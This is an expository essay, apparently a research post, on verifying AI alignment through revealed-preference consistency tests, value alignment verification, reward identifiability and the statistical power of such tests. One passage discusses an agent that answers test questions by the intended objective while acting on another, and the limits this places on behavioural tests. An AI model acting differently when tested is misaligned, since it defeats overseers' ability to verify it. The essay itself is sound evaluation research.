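The assistant placed contradictory orders, (2,4) in the first week and (4,2) in the second. If an objective ranks (4,2) at least as high as (2,4), the assistant wasted at least 20% of its budget in the first week, because it spent 10 on (2,4) when (4,2) cost only 8. If the objective ranks (2,4) higher, the assistant wasted at least 20% in the second week. The average waste over the two weeks is therefore at least 10% under any objective, and some objectives bring it arbitrarily close to 10%. Under √(*vm*), the waste is 20% in both weeks. Half of this is inconsistency, since 10% is the minimum under any objective, and the other half is misfit with √(*vm*).

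| Orders at prices (1,2) and (2,1) | GARP | Average waste by √(*vm*) | Inconsistency | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6,2) and (2,6) | satisfied | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| (2,4) and (4,2) | violated | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| (10,0) and (5,0) | satisfied | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Halevy and colleagues prove that the minimum equals an index of inconsistency that Varian proposed in the same 1990 article. Varian's index is the smallest reduction in the budgets, when comparing bundles, that removes every violation of GARP. If the choices satisfy GARP, the index is zero, so all the waste is misfit.

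They applied the method to an experiment in which each person made 50 choices about dividing money between two equally likely states. One participant satisfied GARP perfectly, but even the best-fitting version of a standard formula for attitudes to risk implied waste of 13.2%. Another violated GARP 114 times, and the same formula implied waste of only 5.6%, of which 2.9 points were inconsistency and the other 2.7 misfit. The formula described the inconsistent person better. (These figures use a root-mean-square average, which gives large mistakes extra weight.)

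In a further experiment with 203 people, the researchers fitted the formula to each person's choices twice, once by minimizing waste and once by minimizing the distance between predicted and actual bundles. They then offered each person pairs of options that the two versions ranked differently. The version that minimized waste correctly predicted 54% of the choices, a small advantage. That figure rose to 62.5% among people whose fitted preferences favoured extremes over mixtures, for whom a bundle close to the best one can be a poor substitute for it.

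These researchers treat misfit as a fault in the formula, because the formula was supposed to describe the person. An evaluator of alignment uses the formula to state what the assistant should maximize, so misfit counts against the assistant. That is fair only if the formula describes what the household wants. *(Non-)Parametric Recoverability of Preferences and Choice Prediction* (Zrill, 2024) reports an experiment on choices under risk in which a popular formula predicted people's choices almost as well as a method that assumes no formula. This is some evidence that simple formulas can describe what people want, but I would not expect it to carry over automatically to everything a household cares about.

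Total waste is easy to calculate because each choice can be scored separately, but the inconsistency part is harder because it depends on all the choices together. Of the 35 inconsistent participants in the first experiment, Halevy and colleagues could compute the inconsistency part exactly for 22 and only roughly for nine. When menus have no prices, they suggest counting the choices that the stated objective ranks below an available option.

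### Settling alignment with a few questions

All these scores concern choices the agent has already made. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) wanted a test of future behavior, in which a robot's answers to a few questions would establish whether it will act as the human wants throughout a given environment.

In their model, the robot moves between states and collects a reward in each. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the type of ground. The robot counts as aligned if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best by its own reward is also best by the human's. It isn't enough for just one of those policies to be best by the human's reward, because a robot whose weights are all zero is indifferent between all policies, so its best policies include terrible ones as well as the human's favourite.

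The result depends on strong assumptions: the evaluator knows the human's reward, the robot maximizes its own reward exactly, the robot's reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's, and the robot's answers reflect its reward.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a map of pavement and lawn. The human assigns a penalty of 1 to each pavement cell and 3 to each lawn cell. The robot's corresponding penalties, *a* and *b*, are unknown. The evaluator asks the robot to choose between a route over four pavement cells and a shortcut over two lawn cells. The human prefers the pavement route because its total penalty is 4, compared with 6 for the shortcut. The robot agrees if 4*a* < 2*b*, or equivalently *b* > 2*a*. If each possible pair of penalties is a point on a plane, the line *b* = 2*a* divides the plane in two, and the robot's choice shows which half contains its penalties. With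 more features, the plane becomes a higher-dimensional space and each half is called a half-space.

The evaluator then offers eight pavement cells or two lawn cells. This time the human prefers the lawn, whose total cost is 6 instead of 8, and the robot agrees if *b* < 4*a*. Together, the two answers place the robot in a wedge where the cost of a lawn cell is between two and four times that of a pavement cell. This makes many other questions redundant. For example, a robot in the wedge must also prefer three pavement cells to two lawn cells. If every other comparison on the map is redundant in the same way, a robot that passes will always take a route the human considers best, even if its own costs for pavement and lawn are 1 and 2.2.

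The general test works the same way. For each state, Brown and colleagues compare the features the robot will encounter after an action that is best for the human with those it will encounter after one that isn't. The features that follow the best action must score higher under the robot's weights. A finite environment produces finitely many such conditions, and linear programming removes the redundant ones.

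A robot that meets all the conditions is certainly aligned. If the human has a single best action in every state, a robot that fails is certainly misaligned. Ties make the test stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the human likes routes A and B equally and prefers both to C, while the robot ranks A first, C second and B last. The robot always takes A, which is one of the human's preferred routes, but it fails the test because it picks C when the evaluator asks it to choose between B and C.

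### How the tests performed

In one simulated world, the robot had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. The reward was 50 for reaching the goal, -1 for each land cell and -50 for each water cell. Two questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions. One tested whether it would go to the goal instead of wandering over more land, and the other tested whether it would choose land over water. On various randomly generated grids, tests made of such questions classified every robot correctly.

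Brown and colleagues then used a driving simulator in which the evaluator had to learn the human's reward from the human's answers. They counted a robot as aligned if it agreed with the human on a pool of more than 1,000 questions, excluding those too close to call. With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 that the human had answered. This shows that six questions could give the same verdicts as the larger pool, but it does not show how the robots would have driven.

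A pilot study using the researchers' own real preferences reached 72% accuracy on a set of robots chosen so that roughly half were aligned. The researchers labelled a robot as aligned if one trajectory that was optimal by its reward looked reasonable, a procedure they call unjustified. The result seems best treated as a sign that the method can be run with people, not as an estimate of how well it works.

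The tests are weaker if the evaluator can only watch what the robot does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment without assumptions about how the robot chooses. For example, a robot that picks at random between a good and a bad action will pick the good one every time in about one of every thousand runs of ten choices. Assuming the robot maximizes a reward rules out this robot, unless it is indifferent between the two actions.

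### From one environment to many

Passing the test on one map doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. The robot with costs of 1 per pavement cell and 2.2 per lawn cell answered both questions correctly. But if a new map offers a choice between five pavement cells and two lawn cells, it takes the lawn because the total cost is 4.4 instead of 5, although the human would prefer the pavement.

Brown and colleagues show how an evaluator who can build environments could close this gap. The evaluator first rescales the human's rewards so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has a reward of 1. For a state with a reward of 0.6, the evaluator then builds two environments. In the first, the robot can either stay in that state forever or take a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst, and it should stay. In the second, the chance of the best state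 is 65%, and it should gamble. A robot that makes both choices correctly must value the state at between 0.55 and 0.65 on its own rescaled reward. The evaluator sets up a similar pair of choices for every state between the worst and the best.

If the two rewards differ by at most 0.05 in every state, the robot can't do much harm in any environment with the same states. For example, if each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, staying in the best state forever is worth 10, and the robot's total reward is at most 1 below the human's optimum. The proof assumes the robot prefers some states to others, because a robot that is indifferent to everything could give the right answers by luck.

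This test offers a way to infer the persistence claim from the alignment claim, and it does not require rewards to be weighted sums of known features. Brown and colleagues describe it as using two queries, but each query covers the robot's whole policy, so with 1,000 states the robot has to make 1,996 choices.

### Missing features and insincere answers

The human and the robot may describe the world in different terms. Suppose the sprinklers were on during the delivery robot's test, so every lawn cell was wet and every pavement cell was dry. A robot that assigns a penalty of 1 to every cell and 2 more to wet cells would give the same answers as one that avoids lawns. It would pass the test, then drive straight across the grass on a dry day. More questions about the same wet lawn and dry pavement would not help. To tell the two robots apart, the evaluator must think of wetness as a possible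 factor and ask about dry lawn or wet pavement.

The opposite mistake is to leave out something the human cares about. If the evaluator's formula has no term for flower beds, passing the test shows that the AI's choices agree with an objective that doesn't penalize crushing flowers.

Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as we like, including those learned by a neural network, and that recent techniques let robots detect when their features fail to explain what a human tells them. They also argue that an approximate set of features can still produce a useful test. These replies seem reasonable for features that affect the human's answers during testing, but they do not help with wetness, because nothing in the test conflicted with the robot's description of the world.

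The mathematics also assumes that the robot's answers reflect the objective it acts on. A robot that knows the intended objective can answer every question according to that objective and still act on a different one. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that finite tests of behaviour cannot identify the true objective of an agent that responds to signs of testing.

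### Later tests that tolerate some error

Later work has given up exactness in return for weaker assumptions. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) replaces the single objective with a large collection of requirements, each specifying a kind of situation, a way of measuring loss and the highest acceptable average loss. The test requires no assumption about whether the system maximizes a reward.

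The household could use wasted expenditure as the loss. One requirement might be that the assistant wastes at most 5% on average in weeks when vegetables are expensive, and another might set the same limit for weeks with guests. The evaluator draws 120 requirements at random, tests each on 35 fresh weeks of the relevant kind, and accepts the assistant only if its average waste is within the limit every time. If the assistant's true average waste is more than 10 percentage points over the limit on more than 5% of all requirements, the theorem implies that it has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. This is because 35 weeks are enough to expose a violation of that size at least half the time, and the 120 draws will probably include several such violations.

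The test takes 4,200 orders, compared with two questions on the island. It still allows serious failures on up to 5% of the requirements. It can also reject a good assistant, since one whose true waste is exactly at the limit will often exceed it by chance. If the developers change the assistant after seeing the results, the evaluator generally has to draw new requirements.

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a robot that infers a person's objective from demonstrations. The robot calculates a high-confidence upper limit on how much reward it might be losing, measured by that objective, and uses the limit to decide when it has seen enough demonstrations.

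Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that their guarantees hold only for the collection of requirements the evaluator draws from. If nobody in the household included a requirement about allergies, the assistant could pass all 120 checks and still order peanuts for someone who is allergic to them.

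## What finite data can refute and what they leave open

If two grocery orders contradict each other, nothing the assistant does later can make both fit one stable objective. A record with no contradictions so far may still gain one with the next order. In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010) use mathematical logic to work out which parts of a theory finite data can refute.

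### Refutation by finite patterns

In their framework, a data set is a finite collection of objects and some observed relations between them. It can be incomplete. For example, we may know that the assistant preferred soup to salad and salad to curry without having seen it choose between soup and curry. A data set refutes a theory if it could not occur in any world where the theory is true. The theory's empirical content is the weakest theory that the same data sets refute.

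Chambers and colleagues prove that this content always consists of statements of the form "for all objects *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, a certain finite list of observations never occurs together." "All swans are white" has this form because it rules out observing a swan that isn't white, but "There is a black swan" doesn't, because no number of white swans would refute it.

GARP has the required form. Let *x* R *y* mean that *x* is directly revealed preferred to *y*, and *x* P *y* that it is strictly so. GARP is then an endless list of prohibitions:

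- for all *x*₁ and *x*₂, never *x*₁ R *x*₂ and *x*₂ P *x*₁;
- for all *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, never *x*₁ R *x*₂, *x*₂ R *x*₃ and *x*₃ P *x*₁;
- and so on, for chains of every length.

Two orders are always enough to expose a violation of the weak axiom, but no fixed number is enough for GARP. With three or more goods, forty orders can violate GARP even if every set of thirty-nine of them satisfies it.

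None of these prohibitions refers to utility. This is surprising, because the consistency claim starts with "there is an objective such that", which sounds like the claim about the black swan. An evaluator who had tried a million utility functions without success could still hope that the next would fit. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017), in *General revealed preference theory*, explain why the consistency claim is testable. If a theory can be written entirely as "for all" statements about observations and hidden parts, it is equivalent to a set of "for all" statements about observations alone. The theory that an agent has a consistent ranking qualifies, because completeness and transitivity are "for all" statements about the hidden ranking. They also prove that if a computer can list the original statements, it can list the observable ones too, so it will detect any record that refutes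 the theory after a finite number of steps.

Some claims go beyond a theory's empirical content. Suppose an assistant ranks orders by the amount of vegetables and uses ready meals only to break ties. This ranking is consistent, but if portions are divisible, no utility function can represent it. No finite record of choices could reveal this, because we can number any finite set of orders from worst to best. "The assistant has a consistent ranking" and "the assistant has a utility function" therefore have the same empirical content.

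An observation can also refute two claims together without refuting either one alone. Suppose the household can sometimes confirm that the assistant understood an allergy warning, but can never confirm that it didn't. Then no observation can refute the claim that the assistant always understands the warning. The claim that it never buys peanuts after understanding the warning can be refuted, but only by a peanut order along with confirmation that it understood. Any peanut order after a warning refutes the two claims together. The order alone doesn't show which claim is false, so the developer can blame a misunderstanding unless the household confirms that the assistant understood.

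### Claims that fit any behaviour

Whether data can refute a claim depends on what the evaluator can observe. Chambers and colleagues show that if the data record only that one option was at least as good as another, and nothing rules out an objective that ranks all options equally, then those data cannot refute the theory that an agent has a consistent ranking. Indifference among all options would fit any such data. An AI that must pick one of two answers, and may be indifferent between them, produces data of this kind. To refute the theory, the evaluator needs evidence of strict preference.

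Any behaviour also fits some objective if every situation is treated as different, for example by counting each rewording of a prompt as a new situation. In the extreme case, an outcome is the entire history of the world. An objective that assigns 1 to every history in which the assistant does what it actually does, and 0 to all others, fits whatever the assistant does.

This observation led to a dispute in AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent, because incoherent behaviour is wasteful and strong optimization should remove it. In one example, an agent pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, and ends up where it started but $150 poorer. Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Even a robot that twitches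 at random maximizes a function that favours exactly those twitches. Shah concluded that coherence theorems cannot, without further assumptions, show that an advanced AI will pursue goals.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) largely agrees with Shah, and examines whether we can avoid the problem by treating outcomes as momentary states of the world. The round trip then looks incoherent, but so do some sensible goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at a single moment may not show whether this has happened. The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, being slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and able to remember the journey. Even if outcomes are states, there is no contradiction until somebody decides which differences to ignore. (A later note on the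 post expresses doubt about its two definitions of coherence but stands by its broad argument.)

If outcomes are defined narrowly enough, choice data can again refute the claim. *A simple toy coherence theorem* shows that when agents care only about the final state they reach, their behaviour is optimal for some assignment of values to final states if their revealed preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a delivery robot ends each day in one of three parking bays. It chooses A when it can reach A or B, B when it can reach B or C, and C when it can reach C or A. If the robot is never indifferent, no values for the bays explain these choices, although values that also depended on the route would.

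Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence still pushes agents towards having goals. Training can push in the same direction. If developers grade an AI only on where it ends up and how much it spent, they penalize it for spending money to return to where it started. Grace's reply is compatible with Shah's objection, because it concerns what kind of agent we should expect, whereas Shah's objection concerns what follows from the theorems alone.

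The household can't use the objective that rewards the assistant's actual history to predict what the assistant will order next week, because we can't write that objective down until we know what the assistant did.

### What the remaining objectives agree on

All the objectives that rationalize a record form its identified set. Nothing in the record distinguishes them, but they may imply the same answers to questions that matter to the household. Varian's 1982 article on testing consumption data also showed how to find the limits on how much those answers can differ.

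Suppose the assistant spends 10 in each of three weeks. It buys (6,2) at prices (1,2), (2,6) at prices (2,1), and (5,5) at prices (1,1), with vegetables listed first as before. These orders satisfy GARP. The evaluator wants to know how many ready meals would make up for removing half a portion of vegetables from (6,2), which means finding the *m* that makes (5.5,*m*) exactly as good as (6,2).

In the first week, the assistant bought (6,2) when it could have bought (5.5,2.25) for 10, so *m* is at least 2.25. In the third week, it bought (5,5) when (6,2) would have cost only 8, so (5,5) is better than (6,2). If the objective is concave, a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse one. The halfway mixture (5.5,3.5) is then at least as good as (6,2), so *m* is at most 3.5.

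Repeating this for other amounts of vegetables produces two boundaries. The inner one encloses the bundles that must be at least as good as (6,2), and the outer one excludes those that can't be better. The indifference curve through (6,2) lies between them. The inner boundary depends on assuming concavity, which purchases at ordinary prices can't confirm.

The evaluator can forecast new orders in a similar way. Suppose both goods cost 1 next week and the assistant has 8 to spend. It can then afford both (6,2) and (2,6). If it buys more than 6 portions of vegetables, its order would have cost less than 10 in the first week, which contradicts its choice of (6,2) that week. If it buys fewer than 2, the order contradicts its choice of (2,6) in the second week. Any amount from 2 to 6 is consistent with the record.

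This range may be narrow enough to be useful. For the household whose objective is √(*vm*), the worst orders in the range are (6,2) and (2,6), both about 87% efficient. So even without knowing the assistant's objective, the evaluator can promise that the assistant will waste no more than about 13% of that week's budget, as long as it keeps maximizing the same objective.

If the assistant has 12 to spend instead of 8, the record doesn't rule out any way of spending the full amount. Every bundle that costs 12 now would have cost more than 10 in all three earlier weeks, so the assistant never chose something else when it could have bought one of these. The evaluator can narrow the forecast to exactly (6,6) by assuming that the objective is homothetic and always has a single best bundle, because the assistant bought (5,5) at the same prices with 10.

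### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

An agent that acts over many steps, such as a robot crossing a map, is usually modelled as maximizing a weighted sum of rewards, where each step's weight is a fraction γ of the previous step's. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit even unlimited data equally well.

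In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described which rewards would make an agent's behaviour optimal. In every state, the agent's action must lead to at least as much expected total reward as any other action would. For a known environment, these conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards. Rewards that satisfy them still do when doubled, and rewards of zero everywhere always satisfy them.

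Another transformation, called potential shaping, can make a reward function look very different without changing what is optimal. We give each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), then add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in a park and zero elsewhere. The robot now gets a bonus of 9 for entering the park and a penalty of 10 for leaving. If it leaves one step after entering, discounting reduces the penalty to 9, which cancels the bonus. If it stays forever, it loses 1 at each later step, which also totals 9 after discounting. The robot therefore takes the same routes as before, even though the new reward function appears to describe a robot that loves entering parks.

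Randomness in the environment can also hide differences between reward functions. Suppose pressing a button sends the robot to garage A or garage B with equal probability. A reward of 10 for either garage gives the button the same expected value as a reward of 20 for A and zero for B. If the button is the only way to reach a garage, the robot's choices can't show whether it values the two garages equally, however many choices we observe.

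The two ambiguities have different consequences on a new map. The park bonuses cancel on any map if γ stays the same, so choosing the wrong reward function from that group does no harm. The garage rewards matter once the robot can steer, because a robot with the unequal rewards will take a long detour to reach A. Skalse and colleagues compare sources of data by the reward transformations that don't change the data, and uses of the inferred reward by the transformations that don't change the result. An evaluator could use the same comparison to decide what data to collect, since an ambiguity is acceptable if it makes no difference in the choices the AI will face.

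### What several environments add

An evaluator who can change the environment can remove much of the ambiguity. For example, giving the robot a direct road to each garage would reveal that the rewards are unequal. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an experimenter who can choose any rules for how actions lead to new states needs only a small number of environments to recover the reward as fully as behaviour allows.

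The method uses the same kind of gamble as Brown and colleagues' test, but it finds the robot's unknown reward instead of checking that reward against the human's. If the robot stays in a state instead of taking a 50% chance of the best one, the state's rescaled reward is at least 0.5, and the next gamble offers a 75% chance. Each environment halves the remaining interval, so ten environments reduce it to less than a thousandth. One environment can offer a suitable gamble in every state, so a larger map needn't require more environments. The reward's original scale and zero point remain unknown, but they don't affect these choices.

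Changing how heavily the agent discounts future rewards can also help. If γ fell to 0.5 while the park bonuses stayed the same, the robot would still gain 9 on entering, but the penalty for leaving one step later would count for only 5. It would visit the park whenever the detour reduced its other rewards by less than 4. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that observing an agent under two sufficiently different discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, can identify its reward up to a constant. Their agent randomizes in a known way that favours more valuable actions, so its choice probabilities also show how strongly it prefers one action to another, but its behaviour in a single environment under one discount rate still does not identify its reward.

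These results hold only if the evaluator knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, and the agent understands every environment and has the same reward in each.

### When more data closes the gap

For choices between bundles, more data eventually settle the assistant's ranking under fairly mild assumptions. Suppose the assistant always prefers more food, and its ranking is continuous, which means that small enough changes to two bundles don't reverse a strict preference between them. The evaluator repeatedly asks it to choose between two bundles, and selects the questions so that, for any possible pair of bundles, the assistant is eventually asked about a pair close to it.

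If the assistant strictly prefers *x* to *y*, it also prefers a slightly smaller bundle *x*′ to a slightly larger bundle *y*′. The evaluator will eventually ask about such a pair, and the assistant will choose *x*′. Since *x* contains more than *x*′, and *y*′ contains more than *y*, that answer proves that the assistant prefers *x* to *y*. The evaluator can therefore establish each strict preference after a finite number of questions. Chambers, Echenique and Nicolas Lambert proved a much more general result in 2021. They gave conditions under which preferences fitted to a growing number of choices converge to the true preference, and extended the analysis to agents that make errors.

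The questions must cover every region where the ranking matters. An objective that changes abruptly at 101 ready meals is not continuous, but a continuous objective could change steeply between 100 and 101, and no number of questions about smaller orders would reveal the change. Even with convergence, the evaluator can't know in advance how many questions will be enough, because the closer *x* and *y* are in value, the more questions it may take to separate them, and the evaluator doesn't know how close they are.

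We need to limit how flexible the objective can be before we can say how many questions are enough. The usual measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension of a class of objectives is the largest number *n* such that, for some set of *n* two-option questions, every possible pattern of answers fits at least one objective in the class. If there is no largest *n*, the dimension is infinite.

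Objectives of the form *av* + *bm*, where *a* and *b* can be positive or negative, have VC dimension 2. One question can reveal whether the assistant likes vegetables, and another whether it likes ready meals. All four patterns of answers are possible, so the dimension is at least 2. But if the assistant likes both, it must also prefer one portion of each to nothing, so a third question about that preference has only one possible answer. Any other set of three questions has a similar restriction, because three directions in a plane are always linearly dependent, so the dimension is at most 2. Weighted sums of *d* features have VC dimension *d*.

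The class of all objectives under which more is better has infinite VC dimension. None of the bundles (1,99), (2,98), (3,97) and so on contains more of both goods than another, so such an objective can rank them in any order. If each question compares two of these bundles and no bundle appears in more than one question, every pattern of answers fits some objective in the class. Fractional portions allow any number of such questions. A few choices that reuse bundles can still form a cycle, which would refute consistency, but a questionnaire that never reuses these bundles cannot reveal a cycle, even with a million questions.

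If the VC dimension is finite, learning theory tells us how many randomly drawn questions are enough to predict most further answers. With high probability, any objective in the class that fits all the answers to that many questions will correctly predict all but a small share of answers to new questions drawn the same way. The required number grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. If the dimension is infinite, no single number is enough for every objective and every way of drawing the questions.

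In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Pathikrit Basu and Echenique calculate the dimension for theories of choice under uncertainty. For expected utility, it grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the world. For Choquet expected utility, which allows the weights on events not to add up like probabilities, it grows exponentially with the number of states. For max-min expected utility, which judges each option by the least favourable of several probability assignments, it is infinite when there are three or more states. An evaluator who suspects that an AI is cautious in this way can't rely on a general bound for the number of questions, and needs to either assume more about the AI's possible beliefs or design questions specifically to test for this caution.

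### Can any test certify alignment?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for verifying alignment can have all three of these properties:

- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system;
- completeness: it never rejects an aligned one;
- tractability: its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system.

The result, which Agarwal calls a trilemma, combines a limit on computation with a limit on evidence.

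Verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable for every network. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide every case. Agarwal notes that deployed language models can't strictly run arbitrary programs, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. Both results concern whole classes of systems and don't show that any particular assistant is hard to verify.

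The limit on evidence assumes that alignment depends on behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. For any finite set of inputs, there are then supposed to be two systems that respond identically to all of them, although one is aligned and the other isn't. A procedure that sees only those responses must give both systems the same verdict. If it certifies them, it isn't sound, and if it rejects them, it isn't complete. (The stated assumption is only that the two systems have different alignment scores. The proof needs the stronger version, in which the scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark.)

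This argument is convincing for tests of behaviour, but Agarwal applies it to all tractable procedures, including those that use a network's weights. Such a procedure can cover infinitely many inputs without testing each one, as the paper's own experiment shows. Agarwal trained a small network to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square, then used its weights to calculate guaranteed bounds on its output. The method certified a region covering 49% of the square and was inconclusive on larger ones. Agarwal presents the failure on the whole square as an example of the limit on evidence. But the network had only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so it may not have met the standard everywhere, in which case withholding the certificate was correct.

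A well-chosen question can also reveal more than the paper's main example suggests. Each system in the example has a threshold θ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 for any input above θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 respond differently only to inputs between those values, so a test that asks only about other inputs can't separate them. But an evaluator who knows the standard can try the input 0.05. The system outputs 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so this test gives the right verdict unless θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal proves that a sound test with *n* questions can wrongly reject a whole range of aligned systems, but the proof sets the standard after the questions have been chosen.

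Language models can differ in far more ways than these threshold systems, so a few well-chosen questions won't show whether they are aligned. Agarwal emphasizes that the trilemma still allows weaker guarantees, such as certifying behaviour only within a stated region. For the grocery assistant, this region might be all weeks with a budget of $100 and prices between $1 and $3. A certificate for that region can be sound and quick to produce because it doesn't cover other prices.

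The other option is to allow a small probability of error, as in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's test. For example, an assistant that fails in more than 1% of the weeks the evaluator draws from has less than a 5% chance of passing in 299 random draws. The argument about identical responses doesn't rule out this guarantee, because it depends on choosing the misaligned system after the questions are known. Here the system is fixed before the questions are drawn at random, so a system that fails often will probably be tested in at least one week when it fails.

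## How likely a test is to catch the wrong objective

A test on 299 random weeks will probably expose an assistant that fails in one week out of 100, but it has only a 3% chance of exposing one that fails in one week out of 10,000. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. The same test can have high power against one alternative and almost none against another, so a figure for power means little unless the alternative is stated.

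Consistency tests need such a figure too, although they involve no sampling. Crawford and De Rock point out that checking whether one consumer's purchases satisfy GARP is just arithmetic, but a pass can still be hard to interpret. A consumer who maximizes nothing might also have passed. To find out how likely that is, we have to specify how such a consumer would choose from the same budgets.

### Random choice along the budget line

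In 1962, the economist Gary Becker described a consumer who spends the whole budget at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely. Stephen Bronars used this consumer in 1987 to calculate the power of GARP, and Crawford and De Rock describe most later methods as variations on his.

The two budgets from the earlier example show how the calculation works. In the first week, the assistant has 10 to spend at prices (1,2). It can buy any quantity of vegetables *v* from 0 to 10, and the rest of the money buys (10 − *v*)/2 ready meals. At the second week's prices, (2,1), this order would cost

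2*v* + (10 − *v*)/2 = 5 + 1.5*v*.

That is within the second week's budget of 10 only if *v* is at most 10/3. A contradiction requires the first week's order to come from this third of the line, which happens with probability 1/3 if the order is random. By the same reasoning, it also requires the second week's order to contain at most 10/3 ready meals, which also has probability 1/3. The choices violate GARP when both conditions hold. Since the random assistant makes its two choices independently, this happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

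An assistant that chooses at random therefore passes eight times out of nine, so a pass on these two budgets is weak evidence of a stable objective. Repeating the test makes a contradiction more likely. If each pair of orders involves different goods and the evaluator tests each pair separately, the chance of at least one contradiction in *n* pairs is 1 − (8/9)ⁿ. If all the pairs involve vegetables and ready meals, the evaluator can also compare orders from different pairs. A contradiction then needs only one dangerous order at each set of prices, and the chance of finding one is (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)².

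| Pairs of orders | Power if each pair involves different goods | Power if all involve the same two goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 45% | 75% |
| 10 | 69% | 97% |
| 25 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The test can catch a wrong objective only if the budget lines cross. If the assistant had 30 to spend in the second week instead of 10, every order that used the whole 30 would have cost at least 15 in the first week, when the assistant had only 10. No pair of orders could then contradict each other, and a thousand such pairs of weeks, each tested separately, would still have no power. Consumer data can have this problem when incomes grow quickly and relative prices change little, but an evaluator who sets the prices and budgets can avoid it.

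A test with high power can still be poor, because Bronars's calculation counts a trivial contradiction the same as a serious one. At prices (1,1.1) and (1.1,1), nearly half of each budget line is dangerous, and the power of a single pair rises to 23%. But an order from one week would have cost at most about 9% less in the other, so the test can find only small contradictions. At prices (1,2) and (2,1), the saving can reach half the budget.

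### Other alternatives to maximizing

Few real agents choose uniformly at random, and the test's power can be completely different for agents that choose in other ways. One assistant might spend a random share of its money on vegetables, but always between 40% and 60%. Its orders never fall in the dangerous third of either line, so the two budgets have no power against it, however often the evaluator repeats them. Another assistant might treat a high price as a sign of quality and always spend at least 70% on the more expensive good. Both of its orders are then dangerous, so a single pair always catches it.

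Crawford and De Rock describe a more realistic alternative, proposed by James Andreoni and colleagues, which draws at random from the choices that people actually made. For the grocery assistant, the evaluator could shuffle the spending shares from the hundred recorded weeks, apply them to the recorded prices and count how often the result violates GARP. If the assistant never spent less than 40% on either good, the evaluator would learn from this count that the budgets were too easy. But the method can understate the test's power when an agent is very regular. If an assistant always splits its money equally, shuffling the shares changes nothing, so the calculated power is zero even on budgets that would catch almost any erratic shopper.

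The same researchers proposed an index that needs no alternative. It measures how much the budgets would have to change before choices that passed the test produced a violation. The passing orders (6,2) and (2,6) would each have cost 14 in the other week, so the budgets would have to grow by 40%. The orders (4,3) and (3,4) would each have cost 11, so the budgets would have to grow by only 10%. The test was more sensitive for the second pair in the sense that it came closer to catching them.

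A test also loses all power if one good's prices or quantities are never recorded. Crawford and De Rock cite a 1988 result by Varian showing that some values for the missing numbers will always make the data pass. If a household knows its assistant bought bread but never wrote down how much, no record of vegetables and ready meals can refute the consistency claim. If only some prices are missing, for example in weeks when the assistant bought none of the good, the test can still have some power.

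### Predictive success

In 1991, the game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a way to combine a test's result with its difficulty. His measure of predictive success is *r* − *a*, where *r* is the share of observed agents that pass and *a* is the share of all possible outcomes that would pass. If every point on a budget line counts equally, *a* is the probability that Bronars's random consumer passes.

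On the two grocery budgets, *a* is 8/9. An assistant that passes scores 1 − 8/9 = 1/9, and one that fails scores −8/9. On budgets that don't cross, *a* is 1 and a passing assistant scores 0. An assistant that chooses at random scores zero on average on any budgets, because its rare large losses cancel its frequent small gains.

A theory with a lower pass rate can score higher on this measure. If 90% of households pass a test that 95% of random consumers would pass, the theory scores −0.05. If 60% pass a test that only 10% of random consumers would pass, it scores 0.5. Selten derived *r* − *a* from a set of axioms, and Crawford and De Rock note that other axioms would lead to other formulas. They think combining the pass rate with the sensitivity of the test matters more than the exact formula.

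Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied the measure to household purchases to learn whether a high pass rate is strong support for economic theory or a sign that almost any choices would pass. The 2010 working paper version describes the data as a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers, covering a broad range of goods. Beatty and Crawford concluded that the measure can radically change our view of how well the theory performs. A report that a language model satisfies GARP should therefore also include how often random answers to the same questions would satisfy it.

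### Coherent agents with the wrong objective

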